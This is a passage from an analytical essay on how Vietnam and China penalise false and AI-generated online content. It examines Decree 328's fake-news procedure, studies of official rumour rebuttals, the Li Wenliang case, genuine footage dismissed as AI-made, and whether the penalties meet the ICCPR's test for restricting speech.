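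A correction, deletion and a warning would have dealt with the harm in Dong's case. Police had her prompt and could see that she had asked for the truth, which a fabricator has no reason to do. They still have a reasonable argument for a penalty, because Dong mass-produced these stories and people who regularly read about invented stabbings will eventually feel less safe than they are. The law would also be useless against content farms if every poster could escape by blaming a chatbot. ByteDance had more opportunity than Dong to prevent the harm, because its chatbot wrote the story and its app published it, but Jiang reports no action against the company.

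### What corrections achieve

Most research on this question concerns official rebuttals of rumours in China. The best-known study, *A War of (Mis)Information* (Huang, 2017), reports two survey experiments from 2012, with 631 and 799 participants. Huang assigned them to five groups: a control group, a group that read two rumours about the authorities, two groups that also read a rebuttal of one rumour, and a group that read rebuttals of both. Participants then rated their belief in the rumours and their trust in the government on seven-point scales.

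One of the rumours concerned the 2011 Wenzhou train crash, which also featured in the conviction of the blogger Qin Zhihui. It claimed that a foreign victim's family had received 30 million euros while Chinese families received 915,000 yuan each. The official denial reduced belief in that figure, but it did not convince participants that the government treated Chinese people and foreigners equally, as Huang explained for Good Authority, a political science site. Trust recovered only if the rebuttal had solid and vivid evidence or the endorsement of a well-known person seen as independent of the government, and officials seldom have either. The participants were also unusually young. About 78% were in their twenties, against 30% of Chinese internet users at the time, according to the study's *Online Appendix*.

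Later studies examined which corrections people believe. Yu, Shen and Min (2022), in *Correcting Science Misinformation in an Authoritarian Country*, found that people were more likely to believe government corrections on science topics when the tone was formal. Chen and Lu (2024), in *In Punishment We Trust*, examined 2,938 posts that rebutted COVID-19 rumours on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Government accounts wrote 61% of them. About 55% offered no evidence, and 19% reported a punishment for whoever spread the rumour.

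Chen and Lu then showed 493 people invented rebuttals of a rumour about new infections in the city of Lanzhou. Each person rated eight posts for credibility on a seven-point scale. Mentioning a punishment raised the rating by 0.54 points, compared with 0.30 for including evidence and 0.25 for describing the rumour in detail. Whether the post came from the local government or local media made no significant difference.

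An agency can therefore gain more credibility by announcing that police have punished someone than by publishing proof. Readers presumably assume that police would not punish a person for telling the truth. The same reasoning would also make a mistaken denial more convincing, although Chen and Lu did not test that.

Zhang and Gao measured people's behavior rather than their beliefs, by comparing about 27,000 Weibo posts about the Chengdu school from just before and just after the rebuttal. The drop in sharing, which included reposting, tagging and calling on others to pay attention, was significant only among users whom their software classed as critics of the government. There was no measurable change in what people said about the facts or in their political attitudes.

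This seems to contradict Huang, who found that rebuttals reduced belief. The methods probably explain much of the difference. Huang asked people privately about rumours he had chosen for them, while Zhang and Gao inferred beliefs from public posts by people who had already taken a side. Censors may also have deleted some of the posts, as Zhang and Gao acknowledge. If the result is right, a rebuttal can end a rumour's spread without persuading the people who shared it. That may be enough for a government worried about disorder, but a rebuttal would work just as well against an accurate complaint.

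Officials also choose which rumours to rebut. In the Duke University master's thesis *Addressing the “Elephant in the Room”*, Chi (2021) found that the Chinese authorities preferred to refute rumours without political implications during the COVID-19 outbreak. Results from the rumours they rebut may therefore not hold for those they avoid.

The main argument for the penalties is that punishing one person deters others from spreading false rumours. This is plausible but untested, and none of these studies measures it. Police case numbers can't show whether it is true, because an increase could mean more fabrication or more policing. A researcher with access to a platform's data could test it by counting invented disaster posts before and after police publicised a batch of punishments, and comparing provinces that announced cases with neighbouring provinces that didn't.

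Corrections can also do harm if they are wrong. In *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, Wang and Huang used a survey experiment and a follow-up survey in China to test what happens when officials deny a story that later proves true. The denial was effective at first. Once people learned that the story was real, they stopped believing the denial, were less inclined to believe a similar one in future, and became less satisfied with the government.

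## Who decides what is false

Penalties for false posts in Vietnam and China usually depend on an official finding of falsity, which is a decision by a state body that a piece of information is false. Sometimes that body is the subject of the post. Wang and Huang measured what happens after people learn that an official denial was wrong, but people only learn this if somebody can re-examine the denial.

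In early 2026 social media accounts claimed that Vietnam's traffic police wanted to fine people VND 5 million for filming officers on duty without their consent, and illustrated the claim with AI-generated images. On 2 February the traffic police department denied proposing this, Dinh Hieu reported. The department knows what it has proposed, so its denial is good evidence. But it also said that such news "affects the credibility of law enforcement agencies" and warned that those who spread it would be held accountable.

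An agency is much less reliable when it judges claims about its own leaders. In March 2025 the Internal Political Security Division of the Ho Chi Minh City police fined someone VND 7.5 million for fake news about the leadership of a police unit, according to SGGP's *Disseminating fake news could incur fines up to VND50 Million (US$1,900)*. The police were in the best position to know the facts but also had the most to lose if the post was true.

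### From a report to a label

Since 5 October 2026, Decree 328 has given Vietnam a written procedure for deciding whether content is false. The video of invented land-office staff demanding bribes illustrates how the procedure would work.

Anyone can report the video through a hotline, a government website or VNeID, the state's digital identity app. Officials may also find it through their own monitoring, or a platform may flag it. The land office can also ask for a check because the video affects it.

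The ministry or People's Committee responsible for the subject then checks the video. For example, the defence ministry checks claims about the military, and the foreign ministry those about foreign affairs. The land-office video would probably go to the local People's Committee, which has an interest in protecting the office's reputation. The Ministry of Public Security handles claims about national security and public order, claims that concern several ministries or provinces, and claims about bodies in the political system outside the state administration, which must include the Communist Party.

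The checkers also identify everyone who made, stored, shared or commented on the video, with help from the Ministry of Public Security if necessary. They can conclude that the video is fake, that it isn't, or that they lack the means to tell. If they see signs of a crime, they pass the case to criminal investigators.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit in Decree 328 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The public, officials, platforms | None |
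| Checking and conclusion | The ministry or People's Committee responsible | None |
| Label | The same body | 24 hours after the conclusion |
| Publication | The same body | Immediately after labelling for the gravest class, otherwise 12 working hours |
| Blocking and removal | Platforms, at officials' request | None |

After labelling the video, officials ask platforms to look for similar content and block it, remove it or add a warning. A post that quotes the video to criticise it could easily disappear too.

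Officials can publish their finding on a website or in the media, and can send it to the person's neighbourhood and employer. The state broadcaster VTV made this its headline when the decree took effect, in *Từ 5/10, người đăng, chia sẻ, bình luận tin giả* (2026), and stressed that it could happen to people who had only shared or commented on a post. Officials must follow the law on access to information when they name someone, but for many people a notice to their employer would still be worse than a fine. No article limits these notices to serious cases, although officials are supposed to consider the severity of the harm.

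The decree includes no step for the accused person to respond before officials reach a conclusion. Officials must keep the documents behind a finding, but they only have to share them with other competent agencies. A person who complains must hand over their own documents on request. If officials conclude that a post was not fake, their website has to show only "Handling completed", the same status as for a post they found false.

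A label comes off if a competent agency concludes that it was wrong, if an inspection finds the same, or if the information no longer counts as fake when it is reviewed. The last ground is presumably for claims that later events confirm. In every case an official body has to reverse the finding, and the decree doesn't require it to tell the neighbours or the employer. A new report can't reopen the case, because the procedure excludes information that an agency has already issued a conclusion on.

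The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, inspects how other ministries and People's Committees do this work. Its inspections are a check on a commune that wants to protect its land office, since the ministry has less at stake. But Decree 328 provides for no outside body to inspect the ministry's own findings. *Việt Nam’s 50 Million Đồng Fake News Fine* (The Vietnamese, 2026) objected in its subtitle that police still decide the "truth" under the earlier fines. The decree gives more agencies a say, but under the ministry's supervision.

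### Leaders' reputations and secret falsehoods

Article 4 of the decree puts information that harms the reputation of the Party, the State or their senior leaders in the same class as information that could incite riots. Officials must check posts in this class first and publicise each finding as soon as they label the post.

Oddly, officials would check an unflattering false story about a senior leader before a sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl, like the one in Đồng Nai. The story belongs to the higher class, while the deepfake belongs to the lower class because it directly harms a specific person within a limited scope. The girl may also wait longer for a public statement that the images are fake, because 12 working hours is a day and a half of office time, or more over a weekend. A rule about large-scale harm to security or public order already covers cases where there's a reasonable argument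 for urgency, such as when a leader appears to announce a war or a bank closure.

Article 4 also sorts fake news by whether it contains information that citizens may see, may see under certain conditions, or may not see at all. The last category makes sense only for posts that are partly true, such as a genuine leaked document with an error in the accompanying text, because a wholly invented story reveals no secret.

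Officials can have platforms remove such a post and block further sharing if they think this necessary to protect the community, the State, security, defence or foreign relations. They do not label the post, publicise it or warn anyone about it. The secrecy has a sensible purpose, since if officials publicly corrected one detail in a leaked account of troop positions, readers could infer that the rest was accurate.

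Officials could use the same rule to hide a leaked inspection report on an unsafe bridge. If they decided that the report was secret and that one figure in the post was wrong, the post would be removed without any public finding that a journalist could check. A researcher who collected every "FAKE NEWS" label in the country would miss these cases. The Ministry of Public Security, which collects the results, could at least publish the number of secret removals without revealing their contents.

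### China's rumour-refuting platforms

China does not have an equivalent decree on how officials reach a finding. Police, health departments and other agencies rebut claims in their own fields, and a national website collects their rebuttals. The China Internet Joint Rumour-Refuting Platform, known as Piyao, opened in August 2018 under the internet regulator and the state news agency Xinhua. It brought together more than 40 existing local platforms. People can use it to look up or report suspected rumours.

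China's 2018 rules on microblogs require companies such as Weibo to set up a system for refuting rumours and to act on their own initiative when they find a rumour. A company can hardly investigate a claim about a police station, so it has to rely on the police statement. One agency's denial can therefore lead several companies to mark or delete the same claim, which looks to a reader like several independent confirmations.

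A rebuttal on such a site is only as good as its evidence, and more than half of the Weibo rebuttals that Chen and Lu studied gave none. A rule requiring every rebuttal to state who checked the claim and how would take officials very little effort to follow, and it would help most when they are right.

### Appeals, and penalties that officials withdrew

A person fined by Vietnamese officials can complain to the office that issued the fine, then to its superior, or sue in an administrative court. The fine generally stays payable in the meantime. Decree 328 mentions complaints about how officials handle fake news but sets no deadlines or procedure for them, so a person whose post was wrongly labelled has to use the general complaints law. It may not be clear whether a label counts as a decision that a court will review.

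In China a person can ask the local government to review a police penalty, normally within 60 days, or sue within six months. In court, the police must prove that the facts and the legal basis support the penalty, which on paper favours the plaintiff. But the courts answer to the same Party leadership as the police, and a person who has already served five days' detention may not think a lawsuit is worthwhile.

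Officials in both countries have backed down over penalties for speech:

- In 2013 police in Gansu withdrew the criminal case against the teenager whom they had detained under the new rumour rules. They gave him seven days' administrative detention instead.
- In 2015 officials in An Giang fined a teacher VND 5 million for a Facebook comment calling the provincial chairman arrogant. They cancelled the fine after the story became national news.
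- In 2017 officials in Thừa Thiên Huế fined a doctor the same amount over a post criticising the health minister, and then revoked it.
- In 2018 prosecutors in China sent back the case of Tan Qindong, a doctor who had called a medicinal liquor "poison" in an online article, because the evidence was insufficient. Police had held him for about three months on suspicion of damaging the product's reputation.

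All four cases attracted wide public attention, and no judge overturned the penalty after a hearing in any of them. They show that officials can correct themselves, but they are probably a poor guide to the chances of someone whose case never makes the news. AI cases would be harder to win through public attention, because a person who made a fabricated video can rarely attract sympathy by saying that it was true.

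### The doctors in Wuhan

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told former classmates in a private chat group that seven people linked to a seafood market had SARS, the coronavirus disease that had killed hundreds in 2002 and 2003. He later added that the virus was a coronavirus and that doctors were still working out its type. Other Wuhan doctors sent similar warnings, and screenshots spread.

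The city's health commission announced the next day that it knew of 27 cases of pneumonia and had found no clear evidence of transmission between people. On 1 January, police said they had dealt with eight people for spreading unverified information about the outbreak. On 3 January, officers called Li to a police station, where he signed a reprimand for making untrue statements that had "seriously disturbed social order". Less than three weeks later, the government locked down the city.

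Li mistakenly called the disease SARS. The virus was new, though related closely enough to SARS that scientists later named it SARS-CoV-2. But he was right that his colleagues needed to protect themselves from a dangerous coronavirus. Police had compared his message with that week's official account, which was less accurate than his.

China's Supreme People's Court published a commentary by Tang Xinghua on its social media account on 28 January, while the outbreak was still growing. Tang wrote that the claim about SARS was not entirely invented, and that if people had believed this "rumour" and started wearing masks and avoiding the market, that might have helped to contain the disease. He proposed that the authorities tolerate inaccurate information if it is basically true, the person spreading it has no malicious intent and it does no serious harm.

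Tang's test, which asks whether the main point was right, is better than the one in Vietnam's decree. Li's message was "only partly true" and arguably disturbed public order, so it could count as fake news under Decree 328. But under Tang's test, police would still have had to decide on 3 January whether the message was basically true, when doctors like Li had the best available evidence. The commentary was also an opinion and did not oblige any police station to change a decision.

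Li died of COVID-19 on 7 February, and public anger was intense. The National Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption body, sent investigators to Wuhan. On 19 March they reported that the reprimand was improper and that police had not followed correct procedure. Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand, apologised to Li's family and disciplined two officers.

The correction took eleven weeks and came after Li's death. Nobody knows how many infections an open discussion in early January would have prevented, and the doctors' silence was only one of several reasons for the slow response. But the case shows a danger of letting an agency judge truth by its own account, because in an emergency the first people to contradict that account may be those with newer information.

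### Genuine footage dismissed as AI-made

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Deepfakes make these denials more believable because people know such videos exist.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether it helps politicians to dismiss real scandals as fake. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using scandals involving four politicians. In the experiments, 11,820 participants read about a scandal and 3,467 saw it on video. Some then read a statement in which the politician called the story fake news or a deepfake. Others read an apology or a plain denial, or saw no response. The researchers then compared the groups' support for the politician.

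The false claims took two forms. One encouraged general doubt by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to back the politician. Both raised support for the politician among voters of different parties, and worked better than silence or an apology. They were at least as effective as a plain denial, which suggests that mentioning fakery may add only a little. The claims mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents helped in one of the two video studies. In another experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain in support.

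The effect on belief was less clear. Participants who became more supportive did not consistently stop believing in the scandal, so some of them may have wanted a reason to stay loyal. The claims also did not generally reduce trust in the media.

It is unclear how far this applies to Vietnam or China. The American participants could assume that journalists were free to respond, and the politicians in the experiments could not remove the story. An official in an authoritarian state can call a video fake, have platforms delete it and fine the person who posted it, so the kind of fact-check that cancelled the politicians' gain may never appear. The finding on video may also be out of date, because the experiments were done before anyone could make convincing AI video on a phone.

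Governments, and not only authoritarian ones, have recently used AI as an excuse to dismiss videos. In September 2025 President Trump said that a video of objects falling from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already explained that it showed maintenance work. He also joked about blaming AI if something really bad happened. Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump’s Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI* mentioned the joke the next day, when Venezuela's government made a similar claim.

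Trump had released footage of an American strike on a boat in the Caribbean that he said had killed 11 people. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that AI had made the video, but admitted he could not be certain which tools had produced it. According to MercoPress' *Caracas claims video of exploding boat was AI-created* (2025), he relied on an alleged assessment by Google's Gemini. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence of how a video was made. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, records that Reuters' initial checks found no sign of manipulation. By the following week the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, was treating the strike as real. "They openly confessed to killing 11 people," he said on state television, according to Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*.

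In October 2026 President Macron of France accused foreign political leaders of spreading AI-generated images of riots in his country. Popular AI (2026) objects in its commentary *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that he did not identify the images. Some may well have been fake, but no one can check his claim without knowing which images he meant, and it casts doubt on all the genuine footage as well.

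Iran shows how the tactic works when a state also controls what people can record. During the crackdown on protesters in January 2026, the authorities cut off almost all internet and phone services, and guards at checkpoints searched phones for protest footage. AI fakes circulated in place of the missing footage. The German broadcaster DW examined one fake video of a night-time march that had over 750,000 views. Government supporters used another fake, which showed hundreds of bodies in a Tehran morgue, to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue, according to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026). France 24 confirmed that the scene in the photograph was real by comparing it with several videos, some filmed in the same courtyard.

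Opponents of Iran's government have also dismissed real evidence as fake. After an American strike hit a school in Minab on 28 February, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot, 2026) describes the case and notes that the Iranian state has long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication, which made its own genuine evidence easier to reject.

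A state that punished false claims about AI consistently would also punish its own officials for making them. Chinese police have listed as a rumour one man's false claim that a company's genuine video was made with AI. If an official wrongly labels genuine footage as fake, the only consequence Decree 328 sets is the removal of the label.

### Deciding quickly, and who else could decide

The governments reply that someone has to decide at once. If a video shows a dam bursting, residents can't wait for a court, and only the agency that runs the dam knows whether it is intact. This argument is strong, because independent fact-checkers would have to call the same agency, and a wrong answer within ten minutes may do less harm than a correct one that comes after people have been hurt rushing to leave.

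The argument supports a quick statement, which officials can correct if it is wrong, but not a quick fine or a letter to somebody's employer, neither of which helps the people near the dam. Decree 328 is also poorly designed for such an emergency because it speeds up the label and the publicity but sets no time limit for the check, which is the slow part.

When officials in An Giang broadcast a warning about a crocodile that did not exist, nobody suggested punishing them for spreading false information. Ordinary people who pass on an alarming report in good faith should not be punished either.

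Independent fact-checkers differ from officials mainly because they have to persuade people. The British organisation Full Fact concluded in *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* that a picture of blood-soaked streets was very likely AI-made, and pointed to nonsensical shop signs that readers could check for themselves. The same article also said that the Iranian authorities had killed thousands of people in the crackdown. An agency with an interest in the matter would have been tempted to report only the fake image and let readers wrongly conclude that the killings had not happened.

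Fact-checkers also choose which claims to examine, can be wrong, and often arrive late. Alimardani and Rigot argue in their Carnegie Endowment article that a fake can succeed just by creating "an interval of doubt". They would rather help witnesses record evidence that can withstand claims that it is fake, using apps that store details of where and when a file came from. This could reduce the need for anyone to rule on whether a video is real, but the same details could lead police to the witness.

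Technical analysis can also be faked. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) discusses an image presented as a heatmap analysis of a photograph from Iran. Heatmaps look scientific to most readers, so anyone who publishes one should say which tool produced it and how often that tool is wrong.

Courts are slower than officials or fact-checkers, but unlike either, they can make the agency show its evidence to the person it accuses and let that person answer. This matters most when the state wants to punish somebody, and by then the emergency is usually over. In Dong's case, officials could have denied the knife attack the same day, and a judge could have examined her chat records a month later. Independent courts can also strike down the rule itself. That isn't realistic in Vietnam and China, where a more modest improvement would be to have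 a different agency make the finding whenever a post concerns the agency that would normally check it.

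## Whether the penalties suppress legitimate speech

Showing that a post is false is not enough to justify punishing the person who made it. People often exaggerate, joke and misremember, and most legal systems punish almost none of this. Judging whether the penalties for AI content suppress legitimate speech requires a definition of "legitimate" that does not come from the governments imposing them.

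### The three-part test

The most widely accepted definition of legitimate speech comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets states restrict expression only if the restriction passes a three-part test. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains each part.

The restriction has to be set by a law precise enough for people to work out how to comply. A rule that gives officials unlimited discretion over what to punish doesn't meet this requirement, even if parliament passed it. The only aims the restriction may serve are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It also has to be necessary and proportionate, so a fine isn't justified if a correction would have dealt with the harm.

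Truth is not one of the listed interests, so a state can't punish a falsehood just for being false, only for harming one of those interests. The Covenant protects images and art as well as words, including deeply offensive expression. According to the committee, it doesn't permit a general ban on erroneous opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. The committee also asks states to consider not penalising untrue statements about public figures that were published by mistake and without malice. The state has to show that its restriction meets the test, and the committee does not allow it a "margin of appreciation", the leeway that European human-rights judges give to governments.

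Legitimate speech is expression that a state cannot restrict without failing at least one part of the test. This definition excludes a knowing hoax about a burst dam but almost certainly includes the Hanoi python video, because nobody has shown that the video threatened any listed interest.

The Covenant binds five of the seven states whose laws were compared above. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* records that Russia ratified it in 1973, Vietnam joined in 1982, and Türkiye ratified it in 2003, Kazakhstan in 2006 and Pakistan in 2010. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so China is obliged only not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The UAE has done neither. Outsiders apply the Covenant's test to China and the UAE, but neither government has promised to meet it.

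Vietnam's constitution guarantees freedom of speech but allows wider limits than the Covenant does. In *New restrictions on freedom of expression in Vietnam*, a report for the human-rights group The 88 Project, Altman-Lupu and Swanton (2025) point out that the constitution permits restrictions for "community well-being" and forbids people to use their rights against "national interests". Neither phrase is on the Covenant's list of grounds for restricting speech. An official who fined someone for disrespecting a lake could therefore comply with the constitution, under "community well-being", and still breach the Covenant.

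The committee does not require restrictions to be "content neutral", meaning unrelated to the message, although Altman-Lupu and Swanton say they must be. It says that restrictions on websites should generally be content-specific, because banning a particular item is better than banning a whole site. A rule against sexual deepfakes is about content and could still pass the test.

### Four premises

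The case against the penalties, assembled from what rights groups and the people affected have said, has four premises:

1. The offences reach speech that deceives nobody.
2. The state is both complainant and judge.
3. People who dispute a penalty have little chance of an independent review.
4. Publicised penalties silence people whom police never contact.

If the first premise is false, the next two matter much less, because a biased judge and a weak appeal do limited damage when only fraudsters face them. The fourth determines the scale of the problem. A few hundred wrongful fines would be unjust to the people who paid them, but the harm would be far greater if millions of others then kept quiet.

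### A man fainting at a petrol station

On 8 April 2026 Hanoi police announced that they had dealt with N.T.D., 21, over an AI image of a man collapsing at a petrol station. His Facebook post read "Fuel prices reverse course - everyone rush to fill up now," according to Tuoi Tre News. Thạch Hãn (2026), in *Hà Nội Police ‘Take Action’ Against Man for AI Image of Fainting*, translates the first part as prices making a "U-turn" and notes that police called the post "false information". N.T.D. admitted making the image to get views, deleted it, promised not to do it again and received a warning.

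Three things in the post could be false or harmful. The first is the claim that fuel prices had changed direction, which anyone could check against the official price and which the police account doesn't identify as the problem. The second is the advice to rush and fill up. It could cause a queue, and this is the best argument for the police because people were already nervous about fuel prices that spring, but advice isn't true or false. The third is the picture, which was fabricated and which the police objected to. A viewer who took it for a photograph would have believed that a stranger had fainted somewhere, and it is hard to think of anything harmful the viewer would do as a result.

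The case is imperfect support for the first premise, because some viewers may well have been fooled. It does show that the offence covers posts in which the deception makes no difference to anybody, and the premise is stronger if it includes them. Under the three-part test, public order would be a legitimate aim, but police would have to connect the danger to the fabricated picture. The warning was mild, which counts in their favour on proportionality, but it still led to the removal of a joke about the cost of living, a subject on which the Covenant protects comment.

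The Covenant doesn't limit protection to people with noble motives. N.T.D. wanted views and not a debate about fuel policy, but that alone doesn't remove the protection, just as a newspaper doesn't lose it for wanting readers.

### How the same offences treat criticism made without AI

Three and a half weeks earlier, Hanoi police had fined an electric-vehicle salesman VND 7.5 million for posting that petrol could rise to VND 40,000 a litre. Tuoi Tre News' *In Vietnam, EV salesman fined for spreading false petrol price rumor* (2026) gives the grounds as potential harm to the reputation of organisations and public confusion. He had an interest in making petrol sound expensive, so some suspicion was reasonable. But his post was a forecast, which could only be proved right or wrong later. He used no AI and was fined, while the man who had fabricated a picture got a warning, so the use of AI does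 not explain the heavier penalty.

Other cases involve plain criticism. At the start of 2025, Vietnam's Decree 168 sharply raised fines for traffic offences. Radio Free Asia's *Vietnam punishes social media poster for complaining about traffic rules* reports that police accused Dang Hoang Ha, a 51-year-old from Hanoi, of posting misleading information to provoke unrest. His posts said that people in Saigon had taken to the streets over the decree, that traffic police were out in force, and "The faster people die, the better". The Ministry of Public Security published a video of his questioning, in which he agreed to delete his old posts. Radio Free Asia mentions no fine.

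The remark about street protests was a claim of fact, so police had grounds to object if Ha invented it. The other two remarks were a complaint and bitter sarcasm. Police treated all three together as misleading information, which illustrates critics' worry that under a broad offence, one dubious sentence can lead police to treat everything else a person has said on the subject as part of the offence.

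In July 2026, police in Sơn La province summoned about 50 people who had commented on or shared content linked to Lê Trung Khoa, a Vietnamese citizen in Germany. A Hanoi court had sentenced him in his absence to 15 years in prison for anti-state propaganda. Police described the content as false, distorted and aimed at opposing the State, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnamese police continue crackdown on anti-state social media activity* (2026). They warned 46 people and fined four a total of just over VND 30 million, or about VND 7.5 million each on average, the standard fine for a false post under the 2020 decree.

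The 46 warnings were milder than prison sentences, but the people involved removed their comments, left the online groups and signed commitments not to do it again, so the speech disappeared whether or not anyone paid a fine. Police took similar action against 63 people in Quảng Ngãi, 135 in Hà Tĩnh and 79 in Đà Nẵng. In total, police in the four provinces acted against more than 320 people for interacting with one exile's content, many times the number in all of Vietnam's publicised AI cases.

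Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* reports that in 2025 Vietnamese police used the "disinformation" fines of VND 5–10 million against people who criticised public policies and the police. That November, they also fined or threatened account owners over "false information" about deadly floods and the government's relief work. Some of those posts may have been dangerous rumours, such as two Facebook pages' claim that Da Lat would run out of fuel. Complaints about relief work are more likely to be legitimate, since flood victims are often the first to know that help hasn't come.

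Officials use the Penal Code for posts they consider more serious. Human Rights Watch counted at least 40 arrests in the first ten months of 2025 for criticising the government or for alleged links to independent religious or political groups. The count covers three criminal articles and includes people arrested for membership, so it does not measure how many people were punished for posts, let alone for AI-generated content. The arrests do show that officials allege fabrication in cases that have nothing to do with hoaxes. Police accused Y Nuen Ayun, a pastor in the Central Highlands, of repeatedly providing "fabricated information" about religious activities there and slandering the government over arrests of Christians.

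### Sorting the AI cases

The main objection to the critics is that cases like Ha's have little to do with AI, and that most reported AI cases concern hoaxes made for money. As a rough check, the table sorts the AI cases described so far. It includes a case if police, a regulator or a court acted against someone, or if officials opened an investigation or filed a complaint, over content made at least partly with AI. It leaves out bulk deletions and counts each operation once, however many people it involved, so the wartime arrests in the UAE are one case.

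Viewers were "probably deceived" if somebody acted on the content or if it presented a believable event or person as real. They were "probably not deceived" if the scene was absurd.

| What the content showed | Viewers probably deceived | Unclear | Viewers probably not deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented events (13) | Chuong My murder; crocodiles in Tieu Can, An Giang and Singapore; Shaoxing fire; Gansu train crash; 1980s death rate; Ningxia flood; Shehong knife attack; strikes on the UAE; Primorye tiger | Da Lat horror channel; Hanoi petrol station | |
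| People outside government (5) | Yu Donglai adverts; celebrity livestream | Cheng Li-wun avatar; Đồng Nai student; woman threatened in Dubai | |
| Companies (1) | Shanghai articles on carmakers | | |
| Officials and police (8) | Chinese adverts with fake police; Gaziantep photographs; two Kazakh governors | Arrest at a Vietnamese border gate; Maryam Nawaz; other Pakistani officials; hug with President Japarov | |
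| Landmarks and public places (2) | | Tet festival gate | Hanoi python |
| Total (29) | 18 | 10 | 1 |

The objection's first premise is true of some AI cases but not of most. Viewers were probably deceived in 18 of the 29 cases and clearly not deceived in one, and the other 10 are unclear. Even if none of the unclear cases involved deception, the premise would be true of only 11 of the 29, or 38%.

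Money is a less common motive than the objection suggests. The aim seems to have been income, sales or an audience in nine of the ten cases from China and four of the nine from Vietnam. No such motive is apparent in the cases from elsewhere.

Deception was also much less common when the content concerned the state or its symbols. Viewers were probably deceived in four of the ten cases about officials, police, landmarks and public places, compared with 14 of the other 19. The sample is too small to prove much, and someone else could reasonably classify two or three cases differently. Still, the difference is consistent with critics' suspicion that officials need less evidence of deception when their own standing is at stake.

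A "probably deceived" entry doesn't mean that the penalty was justified, because some of the people punished had believed what they posted, as police accepted in the Shehong case. An "unclear" entry doesn't count against a penalty when the content involved a real person's face, as with the student in Đồng Nai.

### Why the publicised cases can't show how common abuse is

Most of these 29 cases became public because police announced them, and police have a strong incentive to announce cases that reflect well on them. The cases are therefore not a random sample.

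The share of reported penalties that punish legitimate speech can depend heavily on who chooses the cases. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of every 100 penalties wrongly punish legitimate speech and 80 punish harmful hoaxes. If police are five times as likely to publicise a penalty for a hoax as a wrongful one, the wrongful share among the cases they publicise is 20 ÷ (20 + 5 × 80), or about 5%. If rights groups are instead five times as likely to report a wrongful penalty, the wrongful share among the cases they report is (5 × 20) ÷ (5 × 20 + 80), or about 56%.

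It is unclear whether the cases that Vietnamese police publicise overstate or understate the share of penalties that fall on legitimate speech. Police publicise many trivial cases, apparently as warnings to ordinary users, and they probably would not have announced the python fine if they had thought it embarrassing. Estimating the true share would require a random sample of penalty decisions with the original posts attached, because counting more press releases would not correct for how police choose cases to publicise.

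The publicised cases can show that a type of penalty occurs. The python case alone shows that the offence covers a video that fooled nobody.

### The state as complainant and judge

When a post criticises officials, the same state often decides that it was false, that it did harm and how much the author should pay. Police questioned Ha over posts that complained about police, and their own ministry published his apology. This arrangement may not be accidental. Altman-Lupu and Swanton cite Directive 24, issued by the Communist Party's Political Bureau in July 2023, which orders the government to "fight fake news" in the same passage as populist trends, civil disobedience and "wrongful views". A local officer who reads that could understandably treat them as a single task.

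The Vietnamese state also spreads falsehoods. Altman-Lupu and Swanton cite an investigation by The Intercept into E47, a secret Facebook group with over 3,000 members at its height, many of them apparently state employees. Members spread disinformation, reported critics to the police and abused Facebook's complaint system to have their posts deleted. Facebook removed the group in 2021. The government's tolerance of E47 weakens any claim that it punishes content simply for being false, though it does not excuse private hoaxers.

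In 19 of the 29 AI cases, the content was about neither officials nor a public landmark, so the police had no obvious conflict of interest. A defender of the system can also argue that police everywhere enforce laws that protect police, such as those against assaulting officers. People accept those arrests because a court decides the case, so the argument depends on a court being available. An assault also leaves witnesses and injuries, whereas often only the agency claims to have noticed the harm to its reputation. In Kazakhstan, the governor's office at least complains to the police, which puts some distance between the accuser and the investigator. There is no such distance when a Vietnamese commune police chief fines someone for insulting the commune police.

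### Whether anyone can correct a mistake

Vietnamese and Chinese law both allow people to challenge penalties through complaints and lawsuits, and officials in both countries have withdrawn penalties for speech after a public outcry. The third premise is that complaints and lawsuits rarely help anyone whose case gets no news coverage.

Vietnam's criminal trials give little reason to expect that its courts would hear a challenge to a fine fairly. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) describes dozens of "mobile trials" that authorities held in stadiums, schools and other public places in 2025, and says the courts had decided on guilt beforehand in virtually all of them. This evidence is indirect, because these were criminal trials and not appeals against fines. Still, suing the police over a VND 7.5 million fine would make sense only to someone who expected a fairer hearing than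 defendants facing years in prison receive.

Perhaps few people appeal because few have a case. In Vietnam, at least, nearly everyone in the publicised AI cases admitted what they had done. But an admission made at a police station, sometimes on camera, usually settles only who made the content, not whether it harmed anyone. A lawsuit would take time and might cost more than the fine. The premise looks sound for Vietnam and China, but it is harder to judge in states where such cases go to trial from the start.

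### Whether the fines silence other people

A chilling effect is hard to observe because it consists of things people didn't say, so most of the evidence from Vietnam is anecdotal.

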